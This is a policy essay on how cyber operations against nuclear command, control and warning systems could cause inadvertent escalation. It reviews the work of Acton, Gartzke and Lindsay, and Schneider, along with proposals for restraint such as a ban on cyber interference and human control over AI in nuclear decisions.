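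His example dates from February 1998, when the United States discovered intrusions into its military networks while preparing to bomb Iraq. Richard Clarke, a White House official, later said the government had "assumed" Iraq was responsible. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2023) help explain why. About 2,000 Marines were deploying to the region, and investigators had traced the intruders through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told President Clinton early in the search that these might be the first shots of a cyber war, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. After three weeks, investigators identified two teenagers in California and a slightly older one in Israel who had guided them.

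Officials seem to have been less certain than Clarke's word suggests. Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, quotes Hamre as saying that after about a week "we became convinced that it was probably hackers", although an overseas link left some doubt. The intruders reached only unclassified systems, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The episode shows how easily circumstances can point to the wrong country, but also that officials may begin to doubt their first guess before anyone retaliates. These officials had a week to do so, while leaders whose early-warning satellites were failing might have minutes or hours.

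Gartzke and Lindsay expect attribution to be fairly easy in a nuclear crisis, because the crisis shortens the list of suspects. Acton worries about states reasoning this way. Blaming the opponent may well be correct most of the time, since the opponent has an obvious motive, but it is a mistake when a third party is responsible.

### The cyber commitment problem

In Acton's three routes, the danger begins when a state discovers an intrusion. The political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay worry more about intrusions that go undiscovered. They argue that nuclear deterrence depends on openness. A state can let its enemies count its missiles because knowing the number does little to help them stop an attack. Both sides then have a similar idea of how much damage a war would do, which gives them good reason to compromise.

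Cyber weapons generally work only while they remain secret, since a victim who learns of one can repair the flaw it exploits. A state that had disabled its opponent's nuclear command could not reveal this as a threat without giving up the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. In a crisis, the attacker would see no need to back down because it knew its opponent couldn't retaliate, while the opponent would stand firm because it still trusted its deterrent.

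If the target discovered the intrusion but couldn't repair the damage, it might make concessions or use whatever weapons it still controlled. Repairing the damage would restore the military balance, but what the target had learned about its opponent's intentions could make the crisis worse. Gartzke and Lindsay think the danger is greatest between a strong cyber power and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state would want the capability in case deterrence failed, although having it would make that failure more likely.

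Acton mentions the commitment problem in a note, among the risks he considers less serious. It does seem to require more than the risks he emphasizes, because the attack has to work and stay hidden, whereas mere suspicion can set off the events he describes. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, acknowledges that gaining remote access to nuclear command systems is difficult in practice, though he thinks most nuclear-armed states have some ability to try.

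### Evidence that cyber operations seldom escalate

Ordinary cyber conflict has been much calmer than these arguments might suggest. A Cato Institute paper on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 found few aggressive attacks that sought a decisive effect. It also found that attacks neither led to further attacks nor deterred them. A survey experiment with 800 participants gives weaker support. According to The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), participants chose to limit escalation about 43 per cent of the time, and the result appeared to depend on the type of government involved.

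This restraint may not extend to nuclear command systems. Gartzke and Lindsay are generally sceptical about cyberwar but treat nuclear command as an exception. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) notes that no large database of cyber operations against these systems exists, and instead uses a war game with 580 players in 115 teams.

Each team, usually of four to six people, played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour over a border region. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. One group had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons, another had a matching weakness in its own command system, a third had both, and the last had neither. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and claimed the region. In the second, it invaded and considered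 using nuclear weapons first.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, or about ten teams at most. The rate was 21 per cent among teams with only the cyber weapon and 11 per cent among those with both the weapon and the weakness. None of the teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons, and many of their players said the weakness had made them more restrained. These teams should have been especially dangerous if fear of losing their weapons drove states to strike first.

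Confidence in the cyber weapon seems to have been the greater danger. The researchers described the weapon and the weakness in nearly identical, uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and sometimes played down the weakness. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams with only the weapon used it, as did 92 per cent of teams with both the weapon and the weakness. Just over 30 per cent of teams without the weapon included one in their plans anyway. Many teams combined the cyber weapon with air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

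The game also bears out Acton's concern about delegation. Some teams responded to their weakness by automating nuclear launch or handing authority to lower commanders. One team told those commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on the command system, even a non-nuclear one.

These results count against the simplest version of crisis instability, in which a vulnerable state fires first out of fear. They reveal much less about Acton's three routes, because the researchers told the teams what the weakness was and who could exploit it. No team had to decide whether newly found malware was there to spy, had spread by accident or belonged to a third country. The teams also had no live opponent who could misread their moves. About 71 per cent of the players were American and only 16 per cent claimed nuclear expertise, while the leaders most afraid of a disarming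 strike are in Moscow and Beijing. The researchers also deliberately made the cyber weapon stronger than most real ones would be, so the game may overstate how often leaders would use one.

### How the design of a network changes the risk

Jacquelyn Schneider, who led the war-game study, has since argued in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that experts disagree so much about the danger because they have overlooked the structure of the networks. A network with a few large hubs and few routes between them is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can bring down much of it. A network with many small nodes and many routes can survive heavy losses, though it tends to be slower or more expensive.

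Schneider uses both this difference and entanglement to predict which kind of nuclear use is most likely. Besides inadvertent use, she considers deliberate use, which is a chosen strategy, and accidental use, which happens without anyone deciding to use nuclear weapons.

| | Few large hubs, limited routes | Many small nodes, multiple routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear and conventional networks entangled** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
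| **Nuclear and conventional networks separate** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

If a nuclear network is separate and depends on a few hubs, an attacker can be fairly sure what it is hitting and how much damage it will do, which may tempt it to strike first. If conventional forces share the hubs, the main danger is that the victim will misread a conventional attack, the risk that most concerns Acton. In a dense shared network, each node is a less valuable target, but the complexity makes faults and their consequences harder to understand.

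Separating nuclear from conventional command would lower the risk of inadvertent nuclear use. But unless the state also replaced its few command hubs with many smaller nodes, separation would make the nuclear network a clearer target for a deliberate first strike.

Real command systems do not fit neatly into one cell. Schneider thinks modern warning networks have so many sensors that disabling one would do little harm. This is more reassuring than Acton's 2018 account, in which the United States relied on a handful of warning satellites. But the sensors send their data to a few processing centres that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, and a successful attack on one could blind much of the network. The centres where leaders issue orders are even harder to penetrate and would be the most dangerous to lose.

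Schneider is most concerned about attacks that corrupt data, because officers who find false information in one place may stop trusting the whole system. If nuclear forces were on alert and commanders already had authority to launch, even a small fault might then lead to accidental use of nuclear weapons. She derives these predictions from network theory and public descriptions of nuclear forces, and has not tested them against actual attacks. She notes that people have so far tended to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms.

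### What artificial intelligence changes

By late 2026, AI had made flaws in ordinary software much easier to find, and intruders were using it to work faster. Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. Outsiders can only infer the effect on nuclear command networks, because governments keep secret the details of these systems and any intrusions.

In 2016, Gartzke and Lindsay thought that only a few states with mature intelligence agencies could penetrate a nuclear command system. If AI enables more states or groups to do so, investigators will have more suspects to consider when they find malware, and a mistake like the one in 1998 will become more likely. By Acton's reasoning, a government might also fear an undetected attack simply because it had heard how capable its opponent's AI was.

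AI is also becoming part of nuclear command systems. Hays (2026) writes in *On the Precipice* that the United States is replacing analogue nuclear command equipment with digital systems, which are faster but bring new cyber vulnerabilities. In 2025, the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. He promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use.

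This safeguard does not ensure that the human has accurate information. Schneider explains that machine learning can help a warning network cope with losing some sensors, but that the algorithms are particularly susceptible to manipulated data. Officers who don't understand how the software reached its assessment might accept a false warning, or reject a true one because they no longer trust what they see on the screen.

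## Proposals for restraint and the obstacles to them

Apart from false alarms, every cyber route to escalation that Acton describes begins with one state's operation against another. A state can therefore reduce the danger by choosing its own operations more carefully, even if its adversaries don't.

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton proposes a procedure for approving the riskiest operations. The officers who plan them generally have no training in judging how an adversary would react to discovering an intrusion, so he would bring other experts into the assessment, including intelligence analysts who study foreign leaders. Planners would have to offer at least two options with different risks of escalation, one of which left nuclear forces and C3I systems alone. In the United States, civilians confirmed by the Senate would generally make the decision, but only the president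 could approve interference that would directly affect another state's nuclear forces or C3I.

The procedure begins only after someone recognises that an operation is dangerous. A planned attack on an ordinary military network might never be referred to the president, even though malware that spreads by accident would start in such a network. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) proposes that technical reviewers check cyber operations generally for unintended effects, which would partly close this gap. The paper was produced by a joint project between Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies.

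Some of the most useful decisions are made years before a crisis, including how many troops NATO keeps in the Baltic states. It keeps few there and plans to reinforce them quickly if Russia attacks. In 2019 Acton expected that the United States would probably strike command systems deep inside Russia to give those reinforcements time to arrive. A larger force in the region would make such strikes less necessary, though Moscow would certainly find it provocative.

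### Sturdier warning systems instead of nuclear threats

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review threatened to consider nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear command and warning systems. As far as Acton knew, no earlier administration had made that threat explicitly. He called it utterly disproportionate. An attack on satellites would almost certainly kill nobody, while even a limited nuclear response could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions of people.

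The threat would make more sense if the systems had only nuclear roles, because an enemy would then have little reason to attack them except to prepare for nuclear war. But an enemy losing a conventional war might decide that the threat was a bluff and attack a dual-use warning satellite anyway. The president would then have to start a nuclear war or cast doubt on other American nuclear threats.

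The Biden administration's 2022 review, the most recent, uses broader language. *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda 2026) states that the review gives nuclear weapons the role of deterring "strategic attacks", including non-nuclear attacks that threaten the vital interests of the United States or its allies. An attack on nuclear command systems could easily meet that description, so a nuclear response remains possible.

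Acton would rather make the systems harder to disable. Since separate nuclear and conventional systems would be costly and hard to keep apart, he suggested in 2018 that the United States put perhaps 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites built for other purposes. The country had done something similar for communications during the Cold War. Each sensor would be less capable than a dedicated warning satellite, but an enemy would have to destroy many of them to blind the network.

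This plan would increase entanglement, since an enemy might attack a host satellite for reasons unrelated to missile warning. The United States could tolerate that more easily because losing one sensor would matter much less.

The Pentagon has since moved towards larger numbers of satellites by another route. In 2023 its Space Development Agency began launching missile-tracking satellites into low orbit, the first of a much larger planned network. Satellites in low orbit are vulnerable to radiation from a nuclear explosion in space, and SpaceNews reported in 2024 that an Atlantic Council study had urged the United States to harden its low-orbit nuclear command satellites against it. Large numbers offer more protection against the non-nuclear attacks that concern Acton than against such an explosion.

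### The proposed ban on cyber interference

Acton's most ambitious cyber proposal is an agreement between two or more states not to conduct any cyber operations against one another's nuclear forces and C3I. The ban would cover espionage as well as attacks, because a victim could mistake one for the other.

In 2014, before Acton called for a ban, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig proposed that the United States, Russia and China commit not to launch cyberattacks on each other's nuclear command systems. According to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?*, his main worry was that a state might disable its opponent's nuclear systems and conclude that it could attack without being destroyed in return. Acton's broader ban also addresses intrusions that do no damage but frighten the state that finds them.

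Inspectors could not verify such a ban the way they count missiles in silos, because they can't establish that a government has stayed out of every foreign network it promised to leave alone. Acton thinks the ban might still be enforceable. Each state would presumably scan its own networks continuously, and a state tempted to cheat would have to consider that its target might find the intrusion and respond in kind.

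As a smaller first step, Acton wants states to assure one another that only a head of state or government can authorise a cyber operation against another state's nuclear forces or C3I, including dual-use networks. The assurance would not forbid any operation, so a government could give it without losing a military option. It would also let a leader stop an operation that a military or intelligence agency might otherwise approve alone.

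Other experts have made similar suggestions. Perkovich and colleagues note that decisions to attack nuclear systems have always belonged to the highest authority, but that it is unclear whether this applies to cyber operations. Deep Cuts, a German, American and Russian arms-control project, recommends that governments outline their internal risk assessments to each other and evaluate them together. This might make such assurances easier to believe.

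The assurance could also make a discovered intrusion more alarming. Without it, the victim might blame an overzealous agency, but a victim that believed the assurance would conclude that the other country's leader had personally approved the operation. The measure therefore helps mainly by reducing the number of intrusions.

### Which networks would be off limits?

Acton concedes that the parties would struggle to define what the ban covered, especially where networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Excluding those networks would leave out the systems where misunderstanding is most likely, but including them would require each side to spare systems that its opponent was using to fight a conventional war.

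Perkovich and colleagues limit their version to the "core" of a nuclear command system and suggest several ways to identify it. The two governments could agree on a general description, covering command posts, early-warning systems, weapons, the links between them and essential support such as power supplies. Or each could give the other a list of protected systems. A list would be clearer, but it would show an enemy which systems mattered most.

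Under their least demanding option, which requires no list, a state that found an intruder in a system it considered central would notify the suspected government, which would have to withdraw or offer a convincing explanation. If the suspect was innocent, it could help find the real intruder. This is a practical way to deal with third parties, but it depends on the two governments talking calmly when they trust each other least. The victim would also have to reveal that it had detected the intrusion, and a guilty government could deny everything while learning which of its methods had failed.

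In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2021) propose a measure that avoids much of this difficulty. China, Russia and the United States would keep their satellites a minimum distance from one another's declared high-altitude satellites, some of which carry warnings and orders for nuclear forces. A satellite could pass within that distance if its owner gave notice and followed agreed rules. Each government would check compliance with its own tracking equipment. The United States probably already has what it needs, and China and Russia are likely to acquire it if they lack it.

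The zones would not stop a cyberattack and could not physically prevent other attacks during a war. But they would make an innocent manoeuvre less likely to cause alarm, and might give the owner of a threatened satellite more time to react. China and Russia seem to want the ability to threaten American satellites in high orbits, but Acton and colleagues hope that both countries' growing investment in similar satellites will make them more interested in protection.

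### Can a state deter spying it cannot see?

Acton's enforcement argument works only if a potential cheat expects to be caught. He observes elsewhere in the same article that states may turn to cyber espionage because they think detection is unlikely. A government that expects its hackers to go undetected would have little reason to fear retaliation.

Retaliation in kind also creates a problem when detection succeeds. The victim would punish an intrusion into its nuclear command system by breaking into the other side's, which Acton considers dangerous. If it had blamed the wrong country, an innocent government would find an intruder in its nuclear networks. The victim could instead respond with sanctions or public exposure, which would not require the agreement to rest on a threat of nuclear-related hacking.

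The threat of a response in kind might also restrain one side more than the other. In the Carnegie–Shanghai discussions, Chinese experts generally thought China was weaker in cyberspace and doubted that it could attack American nuclear command systems as effectively as the United States could attack China's. If American officials agreed, they would have little reason to fear such a response. But they may not agree, and China's capabilities may have grown since 2021.

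The ban could still help without perfect enforcement. Officials who opposed a risky operation would have a strong argument to use inside their own government. A state that generally trusted the agreement might also be slower to blame its opponent for malware planted by someone else. However, if that state concluded that its opponent was responsible, the broken promise could make the intrusion look more threatening than it would have without a ban.

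### The case for keeping the options

States would have to give up intelligence as well as weapons, and experts disagree about how valuable that intelligence is. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023), based on discussions between American and Russian experts, recommends that neither country enter the other's nuclear systems, even to spy, in peacetime or periods of tension. It argues that the information gained would probably not be decisive. Perkovich and colleagues consider such information highly valuable, particularly if it shows whether an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike. Without it, a government might also lose evidence that its opponent was *not* preparing to launch. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because they don't know what such intrusions have revealed.

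Supporters of counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's nuclear forces, have a further reason to resist. *Optimal Deterrence* (Acton 2025) draws the opposing case partly from Franklin Miller, an architect of American nuclear strategy. Miller argues that the United States must be able to threaten Russia's and China's most important assets, separately and together, which include their nuclear forces. A study group convened by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2023 accepts that counterforce strikes would probably not spare the United States from unacceptable destruction, but sees moral value in saving some lives "even amidst catastrophe".

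Another argument for counterforce is that an American promise to defend Estonia with nuclear weapons may be easier to believe if Washington thinks it could limit the damage from the resulting war. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press also argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming harder to protect, which suggests that counterforce could become more effective.

These are arguments for counterforce in general, but cyber espionage could overcome one of the main objections to it. In reply to Lieber and Press, who focus on North Korea, Acton argues that mobile missiles can hide under bridges or in tunnels and move when no satellite or drone is watching. An intruder who could read the missiles' positions from a command network wouldn't need to see them. A planner who took damage limitation seriously would have good reason to keep cyber espionage as an option.

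Perkovich and colleagues also consider limiting the ban to peacetime, but this would not fully preserve a state's option to use cyberattacks in war. The Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* explains that a cyberattack on missile systems would almost certainly require access beforehand. A state that honoured a peacetime ban might therefore begin a war without the access it needed.

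Acton's other objections to counterforce apply whether or not mobile missiles can be found. Russia can launch silo-based missiles on warning, China is acquiring the same ability, and both can build more weapons. States can also keep missile positions off their networks. The United States already does this with submarines on nuclear patrol, whose locations only the crews know.

These points make it very unlikely that the United States could fight Russia or China without suffering a catastrophe. They are less conclusive against the Livermore group, which claims only that saving some lives would be worthwhile. Acton answers that counterforce makes nuclear war more likely and so puts more lives at risk than it saves. He may well be right, but that depends on how much counterforce raises the chance of war, which nobody has been able to measure.

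American and Chinese experts in the Carnegie–Shanghai project divided along similar lines. The Chinese participants generally welcomed a promise not to enter core nuclear command systems, but most of the Americans considered it inadvisable or impractical. The Americans assumed China would start any war, and they did not want to give up ways of limiting its missile attacks. They also doubted China would keep its promise. Since the Chinese participants thought their country had little ability to enter such systems, the United States would appear to be giving up more.

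### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

Acton cites a September 2015 agreement as evidence that promises can change behaviour in cyberspace. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal intellectual property to help its companies compete. In 2018 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center assessed that Chinese cyber activity was lower than before the agreement and mostly aimed at defence contractors or at information technology and communications firms. Acton concluded that China had largely, though not completely, stopped hacking for commercial gain.

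Other evidence makes the agreement look less successful. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by China-based groups had begun to fall in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents made the agreement. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with stealing business secrets in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the alleged activity violated the 2015 commitment. The department brought similar charges against two other hackers in 2020. Indictments are accusations and don't measure total theft, but these make it hard to argue that the agreement produced lasting compliance.

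Another weakness of the comparison is that the 2015 agreement left governments free to spy on each other for national security, while Acton's ban would forbid some of the spying they value most. He expects the wish to avoid nuclear war to give them a particularly strong incentive to comply. It might, but the same wish would give officials a reason to keep spying if they believe that watching an enemy's nuclear forces helps prevent war.

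### Where the diplomacy stands in late 2026

No government has publicly adopted Acton's ban, and conditions for negotiating one have worsened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It also barred each side from interfering with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. In July 2026, Acton and Panda wrote that neither country was known to have exceeded the treaty's limits, but doubted this restraint would last. They saw little prospect of an early breakthrough in arms control but noted that Cold War politics had sometimes changed unexpectedly.

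In 2000 the American and Russian presidents signed an agreement to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share early-warning data on missile launches. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, disputes over taxes and legal liability, together with Russian concerns about missile defence, prevented it from opening. Another attempt in 2009 also failed. The organisation now suggests a virtual centre, which might avoid some of these problems.

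The United States and China also disagree about how to begin. Perkovich and colleagues found that American officials wanted China to acknowledge its offensive cyber capabilities, while China wanted the United States to admit that its own were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Chinese officials also believed that the two countries had to build trust before settling specific disputes, whereas American officials thought that concrete steps were the way to build it.

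Acton's recent work concentrates on changes that the United States could make alone. In *Optimal Deterrence*, he calls on it to stop targeting enemy nuclear forces, nuclear C3I and leaders, and to say publicly that it has done so. American nuclear weapons would instead threaten conventional forces and the industries that support them. He also asks planners to consider sparing dual-use C3I from both nuclear and conventional attack. He does not insist on this, because it could make a conventional war harder to fight, and only people with access to classified information could properly judge how much harder.

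Russia and China would doubt such an announcement at first. Acton thinks the United States could gradually persuade them by declining to build more nuclear weapons as their arsenals grew. They would have no comparable way to see whether it was keeping a promise to stay out of their nuclear networks. As of July 2026, according to Acton and Panda, American war plans still included the option of striking enemy nuclear forces, command systems and leaders first. Neither publication calls for the cyber ban, though Acton is writing a book about the escalation risks of non-nuclear weapons and ways to reduce those risks.

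The United States and China have made more progress on artificial intelligence. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

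A promise of human control limits what a state may hand over to its own machines, so China and the United States could both keep it while hacking each other's warning systems. Acton's proposed ban would limit what a state may do to another state's networks.
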